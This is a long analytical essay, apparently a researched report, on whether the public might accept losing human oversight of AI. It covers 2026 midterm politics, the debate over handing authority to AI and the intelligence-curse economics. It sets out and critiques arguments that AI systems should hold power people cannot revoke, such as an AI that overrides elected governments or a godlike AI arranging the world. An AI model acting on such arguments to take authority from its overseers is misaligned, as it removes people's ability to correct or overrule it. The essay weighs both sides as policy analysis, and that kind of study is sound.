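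The ballot measures are the strongest evidence that the public can refuse something the AI industry wants, because voters decided a single question and the result was binding, or at least hard for politicians to ignore. But the votes were about data centres, and they did not decide whether anyone can reverse an AI system's decisions. A resident who keeps a data centre out of her county can still use AI that runs in someone else's.

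The candidate races are harder to interpret. Super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on contests for 68 House and Senate seats, either to support AI or to support regulating it. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

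The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stan notes that most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so a good year for Democrats probably explains at least some of the industry's defeats.

A Democratic primary in New York in June removes the party difference, but the top two candidates both campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against one of them, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, the best-known AI safety candidate, finished second to Micah Lasher, but the result was not a rejection of AI safety.

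The AI industry has at least struggled to overcome public opinion with political spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, one of the super PACs, spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway.

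Opposition has achieved less in national policy. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI down, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", and said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, and Trump can veto what it passes. The midterms have therefore given opponents of rapid AI development more allies in Washington, but not a federal law that lets the public overrule or stop an AI system.

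### Whether dislike will become resistance

Opponents of AI also have to compete with other causes for voters' attention. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll for a new organisation that Bores founded. Voters of both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. In a separate survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

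At the midterms, about 3 in 10 voters called the state of democracy the most important issue facing the country, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), so a large minority does vote on safeguards when it believes they are in danger. About 4 in 10 named the economy, which suggests an opening for a government that can deliver AI-driven growth. Concern for democracy could turn voters against losing the ability to overrule AI systems only if they came to see that loss as a threat to democracy.

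Some people dislike what is happening but do not expect to influence it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." Someone in his position counts as a critic in a poll, but if he does nothing, he also acquiesces out of resignation. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* suggests that his doubts about official protection are common.

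Jain thinks opinion could still move quickly once people feel the harm. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected a right to abortion across the United States, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. On this view, low interest in AI today is a poor guide to how people will vote after mass layoffs or a disaster.

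The comparison works better for jobs than for oversight. A laid-off worker knows what she has lost and when, but the city's claimants got their money faster and never learned that nobody could reopen their files. If AI caused both losses at once, anger over jobs might lead voters to defend oversight as well. But a government that replaced the lost wages could calm that anger without restoring anyone's ability to overrule the AI.

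## The case that accepting the exchange would be reasonable

Suppose the claimants in the invented city learn that nobody can reopen their files any more, and most of them still want to keep the new system. They remember how slow and error-prone the office was under the caseworkers, and they think the new system works better. Nobody has tricked them, and no patron will stop their payments if they complain.

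The blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of choice on a much larger scale in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. A handover is the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from people to AI systems. Alexander treats the state as a service provider, and thinks people may automate its services as they automate others. If he is right, someone who gives up control for better results has not necessarily been fooled or bribed.

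Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes between two views critics tend to lump together. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even if this greatly harms human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, and think the best way to serve them may be to give positions of control to aligned AI systems, which reliably pursue what people would want them to pursue.

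### Five forms of handover

Alexander distinguishes five forms, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name refers to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Army officers who saw themselves as guardians of his principles removed elected governments several times and later returned power to civilians. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when they threatened the constitution.

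The name President Claude, after Anthropic's AI model, suggests an AI in executive office, and Parliament of Angels suggests many AI systems deliberating as a legislature. An AI acting as a night-watchman state, a term from political philosophy, would protect people from force, theft and fraud and otherwise leave them alone. In the last form, people ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit", in the wording Teslo quotes. She reads Alexander as favouring this last form, provided people have first satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned.

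How much governing an AI does is a poor guide to how much oversight people lose. Voters could perhaps dismiss an AI president that ran every department, if the constitution still let them. A Kemalist AI might do nothing for thirty years, yet nobody could overrule it when it decided that an elected government had gone too far.

### The dispute over who wants this

In November 2026, people argued more about which AI companies agreed with Alexander's reasoning than about the reasoning itself. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of November 25, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. "Some employees" could mean a handful or most of the company. According to Mills, these employees reason that people would be foolish, and perhaps even wrong, to keep control once AI has proved better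 than anyone at curing diseases or averting disasters. They compare this to driving, which they say people have good reason to do less once there is statistical evidence that self-driving cars are safer.

Mills linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quoted him as saying there would be many cases where people want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

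Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he drew a comparison with autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He also accused Axios, which stood by its report, of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

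The distinction between automating a task and governing is clear for Amodei's examples, because a cancer drug has no authority over anyone. It is much less clear for a benefits office, where an AI can complete each housing claim from beginning to end, but its decisions on a few thousand claims amount to the city's housing policy. One way to clarify the distinction is to say that AI governs when its decisions bind people who have no human to appeal to. By that test, the software began governing the invented city on the day the fourth caseworker left, although it did the same work as the day before.

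Observers disagree about how credible Amodei's denial is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which he doubts Anthropic fully approved. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing supports the inference Amodei rejects, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which describes the present model but not what anyone at Anthropic hopes for later.

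Teslo estimates that between 30 and 40 percent of people in AI safety outside the labs are handoverists of some kind, and that the share is larger among core staff inside the labs. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote her essay, so her estimate is an informed impression rather than a survey result. She objects to a handover partly because even the happy versions look to her close to a dystopia, and partly because she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterward or when most of humanity would have consented.

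Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many in the industry accept a handover without wanting it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October and presents the views as his own, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry share an intuition that AI will inevitably run companies and governments, and that this is different from agreeing that it should. Someone who accepts a handover because it seems inevitable hasn't judged the new arrangement to be better, so Alexander's argument doesn't support her acceptance.

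Ball argued against inevitability by saying that, five or ten years ago, believers in it would have expected today's AI systems to cause far more joblessness than they have. This is a fair point about the speed of displacement, but it doesn't address whether people would be right to hand over control if they could. He also conceded that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

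Executives at rival companies have been blunter. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over, and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei dismissed unnamed rivals' talk of human control as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they all sell products that automate more and more work. These executives work for competing companies, and opposing a handover is popular, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

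In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, promise that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They do not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

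Mowshowitz mainly faults the critics for gaps like these. He dislikes handover too, but apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he has seen looks to him either worse or too unstable to last. He considers the researcher Boaz Barak a good example of the difficulty. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. But this would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a cap.

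Mowshowitz's point weakens the critics' position but does little to strengthen Alexander's. If every way of living with superintelligence is bad, handing over control may be the least bad, but the lack of good options is also a strong reason not to build superintelligence.

### The argument in steps

The case for accepting the exchange has four premises:

1. Public institutions matter because of what they do for people, and who runs them matters only as far as it affects that.
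2. AI systems could run these institutions better than people can, by standards that people themselves accept.
3. People could establish this before they gave up control.
4. People could not get the same benefits and keep control as well, at least at a price worth paying.

If all four are true, people who give up control are acting reasonably. The argument doesn't assume that they are ignorant, frightened or paid by anyone. It is about what people should accept, so it can be sound even though most Americans currently tell pollsters they don't want an AI-run future.

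The claim that AI could do better is most plausible where everyone agrees what a mistake is. A wrongful rejection is a mistake under the city's own rules, and the system makes fewer of them. But the city must also decide whether families with children should get housing before single people who have waited longer, and neither answer is an error. Much of politics consists of such disputes. A defender can say an AI could consult every resident, which no council has ever managed. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh strong preferences against weak ones, and present residents against future ones, and people disagree about that too.

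Proving the AI's quality in advance is harder than the comparison with cars suggests. A fleet makes millions of trips, most of them independent of one another, and engineers learn from each crash while the other cars keep running. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean trips put it below one in a thousand. But society would hand over control only once. Years of good behaviour beforehand would be evidence about how an AI acts while people can still stop it, but people need to know how it will act when they can't. Teslo wonders how anyone could ever determine that an AI is benevolent, and the favoured form of handover depends entirely on someone having done so.

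Whether people can get the benefits of AI without losing control varies from case to case. A hospital can use an AI to read scans and keep a radiologist who can overrule it. The argument for a full handover depends on the stronger claim that human review eventually loses more lives and money than it saves. That may become true in some fields, if reviewers are usually wrong when they overrule the AI.

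### Whether results are enough

The first premise has drawn the most philosophical attention, much of it long before anyone applied the premise to AI. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for regarding a government as legitimate. A government has input legitimacy when people's participation makes its decisions reflect what they want, and output legitimacy when its decisions effectively serve their common interests. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, where voters lack the strong shared identity that makes a defeated minority accept a majority's decision, but where common institutions can solve problems that single countries can't.

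Supporters of the exchange could claim that an AI government has output legitimacy, which comes from good results, and could cite central banks as a respectable precedent. Many legislatures have let unelected economists set interest rates because politicians facing an election are tempted to cut them. Few voters could explain how the bank reaches its decisions, and most are content with the arrangement.

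Scharpf's account supports this case less than it first seems to, because he did not think good results were enough. He wanted institutions that gave rulers lasting reasons to serve the public, such as elections, independent expert bodies with limited tasks, and negotiation among the affected parties. He also thought results could justify a narrower range of policies than participation could, since a policy that takes from some people to give to others doesn't serve an interest they share. A central bank meets these conditions fairly well because it has a narrow mandate, which the legislature that wrote it can usually change, while an AI with authority to arrange the world would have neither limit.

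### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit rejects the first premise. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom is the absence of domination, and that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not she uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but he is still unfree because he can do so only as long as the master stays kind.

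Elon Musk has said that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. A well-loved Labrador has food, warmth, medical care and an owner who wants it to be happy, but no say in whether its owner moves house or has it neutered. On Pettit's account, people in that position would have lost their freedom even if they all enjoyed their lives.

Other philosophers, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to stop her from acting, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere removes very little of it. Supporters of the exchange can add that human masters are dangerous largely because their moods change, they run into debt, and their power passes to heirs. A reliably aligned AI would be far steadier, so the probability that it would interfere might be close to zero.

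Whether such an AI dominates anyone, even by Pettit's standards, depends on which of his definitions one uses. In 1997 he called interference arbitrary when nothing forces the person interfering to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. An AI whose training compelled it to do so might pass. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), his test was whether the people subject to the interference control it, and a godlike AI would fail that test however good its motives were. The later definition also covers a problem that the earlier one can miss, which is that the power belongs to the company if it can retrain the AI and to the AI if nobody can.

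Amodei sides with Pettit in his remark about autocracy, since he would refuse a more efficient government that people did not control. But a person can value self-government highly without valuing it above everything else. Pettit shows that a parent would lose something by accepting an AI health service that would save her child's life, but he does not show that the loss would be too great.

A related objection concerns personal life more than political power. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) lists several experiences that gave him the same feeling as reading Alexander's and Amodei's essays. One was watching a friend who had never run *Pokémon Blue* set a world record in a computer-assisted speedrun of the game after prompting Claude for a couple of days to improve it. Judged by results, this was a complete success. Someone who thinks part of the point of such a record is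 learning to set it will disagree, and may feel the same way about a society that solves its problems without its members.

### Wants that shrink to fit

If people were content after a handover, their contentment might have a bad cause. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied adaptive preferences, which are wants that shrink to fit what is available. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's tastes change without its noticing, because wanting what it can't have is unpleasant. It hasn't learned anything about the grapes or deliberately trained itself to want less.

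Zhou writes that he once concluded, partly because of AI, that his artistic skills would always be minimal. Someone who reaches that conclusion may soon stop wanting to draw. In the same way, residents who can no longer change a decision may come to feel that politics was always tedious, and they would report being satisfied in a survey. This change in what people want would explain how Tocqueville's fear about people who lose the habit of governing themselves could come true.

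Defenders of handover can reply that people's love of control, and of work, may itself be an adaptive preference. For all of history, people had to run their own affairs because nobody wiser was available to do it, so they may have come to value what they had to do anyway. Elster's discussion suggests testing this by giving people the option again. A preference that came only from habit tends to reverse when circumstances do, while one that came from experience of both ways of living tends to last. If residents had lived under both caseworkers and the machine, and chose the machine when the city offered to bring the caseworkers back, they would have a strong claim to know what they want.

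Adaptive preferences are a greater problem for a gradual loss of oversight than for a deliberate handover. People who vote on a handover today still have the preferences they grew up with, but people who lose control through twenty years of small staff cuts may not face the question until they no longer care about the answer.

### What valid consent would need

An exchange can be good for people who never agreed to it. A surgeon who removes a diseased appendix from a patient who said no has wronged the patient, even though the operation was in his interest. For consent to count, people ordinarily need to know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative, and in most cases be able to change their minds. Defenders of handover address each of these conditions.

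**Information.** Patients agree to operations they could not explain, and voters approve constitutions they haven't read, relying on people who understand them. Handoverists think the public could likewise rely on experts who had tested an AI. The comparison holds as long as the experts can assess the AI. Examiners who license surgeons know surgery, but nobody who examined a superintelligence would know as much as it did, and much of the testing would depend on other AI systems. OpenAI has proposed tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor the models. If labs kept to that limit, they would at least stop before informed consent became impossible.

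**A real alternative.** In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that a poor peasant consents to his government by staying in the country, when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The lab employee who told Teslo he could see no other option was describing this kind of choice for everyone.

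Defenders can answer that people can still validly consent when they have no acceptable alternative, as when a patient agrees to surgery she would die without. But her surgeon didn't cause the disease. If AI companies build systems that nobody can control, and then offer a handover as the only safe way to live with them, they will have created the emergency that pushes people to accept. Roon, an OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes organisations converging on bringing advanced AI about faster, whatever goal they started with. That may excuse any one company, since its rivals would have gone ahead anyway, but the public would still have no better choice.

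John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. The same objection could apply to giving up human oversight of AI if the public couldn't later take it back. Supporters of the exchange can reply that people often make irrevocable choices, such as having children or donating a kidney, and that countries sometimes bind themselves deliberately. For example, a constitution that is nearly impossible to amend protects minorities because a later majority can't easily undo those protections.

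Some invented numbers show how much the power to revoke is worth. Suppose human government produces 100 points of welfare a year, and a good AI government 150. An AI government that turns out badly produces nothing. If people can revoke the handover, they notice the failure after one year and go back to governing themselves. Over fifty years the totals are:

| | The AI governs well | The AI governs badly |
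|---|---|---|
| **No handover** | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Handover that people can revoke** | 7,500 | 4,900 |
| **Permanent handover** | 7,500 | 0 |

A permanent handover beats human government only if the chance that the AI is good is above two in three, but if people can revoke the handover, a chance of one in 26 is enough. People could therefore reasonably try an AI government they seriously doubted, if they were sure they could revoke it.

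Defenders' best reply uses the same numbers. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the AI is good expects 7,474 points from the revocable handover and 7,425 from the permanent one. The difference is 49 points over fifty years, or about one a year. If keeping enough trained people to take back control would lose her more than that, she should let them go. The council did this with its caseworkers, which would have been sensible if it had been right to be so sure. At 90 percent, keeping them is worth almost ten points a year. The calculation also scores a disaster as zero, so anyone who thinks a bad AI government could be worse than nothing should give up more points to keep them.

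Consent to a handover also has to cover people who refuse it and people who have not been born. Democracies already bind both groups, and defenders see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. But an outvoted citizen accepts a decision partly because she can try to reverse it at the next election, and her children will be able to vote too. A permanent handover would take that chance away from both groups. A council that wanted its residents' consent could let them vote on the system every five years and, if possible, keep enough caseworkers practised to take the work back if residents voted against it. Residents who voted to renew the system would have made the exchange knowingly, and their children could vote to end it.

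## The case that the benefits would not last

Residents who voted to renew the city's AI system would be relying on the council to keep paying them. If AI ends the government's need for people's work, taxes and obedience, people who give up some control in return for benefits also give up their means of making anyone keep providing those benefits.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the claim that powerful organisations look after people because people bring them money through taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting, rather than out of kindness. A state that lives on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Similarly, technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because engineers who are hard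 to replace can leave.

Next, AI takes over most paid work. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior people as the systems improve. Wages and the taxes on them shrink, so the state comes to depend for revenue on AI companies and the firms that supply them with land, energy and machines. It then has little financial reason to invest in its people. Many parents still want a human to teach their children, but the state no longer recovers the cost of a school from the pupils' future taxes, and parents without wages can't pay for a school themselves.

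Finally, people lose the power to object. They have no work to withhold and little money, and AI helps the state police them. Drago and Laine call the loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies and similar firms approaches the oil states' figures, the intelligence curse has begun.

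The oil states have had very different histories. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

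Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear for their own survival. Threats of revolt pushed Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. So a government that lives on oil can still provide for its people, but its rulers decide whether to, and they have often done so out of fear.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. AI won't run out, and it could do those jobs too. They don't think this outcome is inevitable, and they want developers to build AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Their argument weakens the longer people keep doing work that machines can't, and they expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do office work.

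### What those in power would pay

In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), Acemoglu and Robinson model a society where a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt destroys part of that year's income, so the poor lose least by revolting in a recession. The elite fear a revolution because they would lose everything, so in a recession they tax themselves just enough to prevent one. They stop paying when the recession ends.

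The poor can foresee that the benefits would not last. If they would gain enough from a revolution, no temporary payment will satisfy them, and the elite have to let them vote. The vote is a more credible promise than money because it gives the poor control over future taxes.

A simpler model leaves out the recessions and lets the size of the threat vary. Suppose those in power control all of a country's output, *Y*, and care only about how much of it they keep. Citizens can impose a loss of *L* by striking, refusing to pay taxes or revolting, and will do so unless they receive a payment, *T*. Those in power keep *Y* − *T* if they pay and *Y* − *L* if they refuse, so they will pay only if *T* is no larger than *L*. Output cancels out of the comparison, so getting richer doesn't make them willing to pay more. The numbers below are invented.

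| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Loss that citizens could impose** | 60 | 5 |
| **Most that those in power would pay** | 60 | 5 |
| **That payment as a share of output** | 60% | 0.5% |

Output grows tenfold, but the most citizens can obtain falls by more than nine-tenths. They might well get less than that, since those in power will give no more than they have to.

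Now suppose that, before automation, those in power promise to pay citizens 200 a year forever if they let AI take over the offices, factories and police. Citizens could get only 60 a year by threatening to revolt, and the promise may be sincere. Once automation is complete, however, keeping the promise costs 200 a year and breaking it costs 5. Citizens who foresee this should use their leverage before it shrinks, and ask for something that will be expensive to take back.

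In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, more frequent recessions make it easier for the elite to avoid revolution without granting the vote. The poor can believe that the elite's payments to them will continue because they expect to be able to threaten revolution again soon. Full automation would be the opposite case, because the threat would disappear permanently.

The loss of 5 is the least certain number in the example. An automated economy might depend on a few hundred data centres and power lines, and the technicians who maintain them might be able to do enormous damage by walking out. But the technicians might use that leverage only for themselves. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would protect the wider public, because they expect governments with advanced AI to detect nearly every serious threat and perhaps to defeat armed uprisings with drones. A regime that bought off its people could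 also go back to repressing them.

### Whether comfort would be cheap enough to keep

The model leaves out goodwill, and a very rich society might need little of it to support its citizens. Before automation, citizens could obtain at most 60, which would be only 6 percent of output afterwards. Fear would account for 5 of that 60, and the other 55 could come from sympathy, habit, or a wish not to live among destitute people. Drago and Laine accept that something like this could happen. Their best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can change anything.

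Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how far goodwill goes when the recipients have no leverage. In recent years, rich countries have given roughly a third of one percent of national income to people abroad, who cannot vote in their elections or strike in their factories. In the example, goodwill would have to provide 5.5 percent, more than fifteen times as much. People usually feel more obligation to fellow citizens than to foreigners, so this may be possible, but it would be a great deal to expect from sympathy alone.

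Drago and Laine reply that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, however rich a society becomes. A state that taxes AI to support its people could fall behind one that doesn't. How far it falls behind depends on what it promises. Two rival states might each start with an output of 1,000 and grow by 30 percent a year if they reinvested everything. If one of them instead spends 6 percent of its output on its people every year, it will be about 24 percent smaller than its rival after twenty years. If it spends a fixed 60 a year, it will be only about 6 percent smaller, because 60 soon becomes a trivial share of its output. A promise of basic comfort could therefore survive competition that would put heavy pressure on a promise to share the growth.

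A fixed payment may not keep buying the same standard of living. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett's point that when other inputs grow and land does not, landowners can take a rising share of output. People on a fixed income would then bid for homes and energy against companies that want the same land for data centres.

Habit could last a long time, but Drago and Laine think that incentives usually win in the end. They give the example of bronze weapons, which were so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. These changes were slow, so even if the argument is right about the long run, it may not help much in predicting the first few decades of abundance.

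### Whether votes would still count

If hardly anyone worked, people could still vote to protect their benefits, but they would lack the allies that pensioners have among workers. Pensioners are a good reason to think that people can keep their benefits after they stop being useful to the economy. Most of them no longer work and can't strike, yet democracies spend heavily on them, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This is partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. Workers also back pensions, because they would otherwise have to support their own parents and because they expect to retire one day.

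There is similar evidence from oil-producing countries. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and an active press before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse, but they worry that few countries govern themselves as well as Norway. Norway has also never faced the extreme case of a state that doesn't need workers, since oil provides only about 30 percent of its revenue and it still depends heavily on people who work.

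Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows how voters could lose their power. In the model, democracy is secure if a coup would cost the rich more than they would save in taxes. A coup deters the rich because it disrupts the economy and destroys part of everyone's income. Inequality makes a coup more attractive to them, because voters in an unequal society set higher taxes. AI could weaken the deterrent, since machines would keep producing through a general strike. It could also give the rich more reason to attempt a coup, because if a few people owned most of the machines, voters would have good reason to tax them heavily. A leader who expanded their power gradually, weakening the courts one law at a time, might avoid even the disruption of a coup.

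Votes also protect benefits only if elected governments can still direct the AI systems that produce and distribute them. Voters whose governments can do that have kept a large part of human oversight. Democracy could therefore preserve the benefits for a public that let AI run its services but could still change what the AI did, though it would do much less for one that had accepted abundance in place of that power.

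### Owning a share

A legislature can cut a cash transfer in its next budget, but seizing people's property is harder, partly because it alarms other property owners. In an earlier version of their paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) suggest that land and education reforms can help secure democracy because such reforms are hard to reverse. Their possible examples are Costa Rica after 1948 and Venezuela after 1958. Venezuela's democracy lasted about forty years before Chávez came to power.

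Ownership isn't completely safe either. After the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, the new rulers returned land to the landowners who had supported them. Education is much harder to confiscate, but AI that can do an educated person's job would take away much of its market value. Shares in AI companies could become more valuable as AI improves, but a government could seize them.

Several American proposals would give the public some kind of share. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes an OpenAI plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. Amodei wrote in June that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, many people will probably need long-term income support. He suggested a universal basic income paid for by taxes on companies or capital gains, and mentioned universal capital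 accounts. Such accounts would be harder to take away than a basic income if people held the assets in their own names.

President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. He told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution", or giving people assets at the start, to handing out cash. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate shares to the proposed fund and Anthropic was not taking part.

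By early July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the June valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each person about $6. A stake of this size wouldn't let the public decide anything, and it would make the government a part-owner of a company it is supposed to regulate. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

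Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. In June he introduced a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and could use their votes to block decisions that harm the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from his office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

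That money might not appear. The commission could not sell the stock, so the payments would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms don't make a profit. The release also says the fund could eventually help pay for health care, education and housing. But 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 to everyone would use nearly all of it.

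Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad, though the bill includes rules meant to stop companies from moving to avoid the tax. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Chow reported that Democrats won control of the next Congress in the November midterms, but the bill expires with the current one in January. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. Landymore described polling in which most Americans support the transfer of half the companies' stock, and Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, reports growing support among workers. Drago and Laine are pessimistic about redistribution on this scale. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes every large past reduction to war, revolution, state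 collapse or pandemic.

A token tax would raise money from the use of AI instead of its ownership. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on sales to final users. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens sold. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

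The token tax is a research proposal, and Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass one before those governments lose their incentive. Cloud computing firms would check the token counts that AI companies reported, and governments could charge a standard amount when the count was unreliable. Irwin and colleagues admit that neither method works well enough yet, so for now auditors would need access to the inside of the models. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers. The United States might retaliate against countries that adopted it, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

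They support this by overstating the oil comparison. They write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. Still, their advice about timing fits the simple model, in which citizens should bargain while they can still impose a loss of 60. The tax itself would give the public no say over AI. It would make the government more dependent on AI for revenue, as Drago and Laine fear, but it would also give the government some reason to care whether people can afford AI services.

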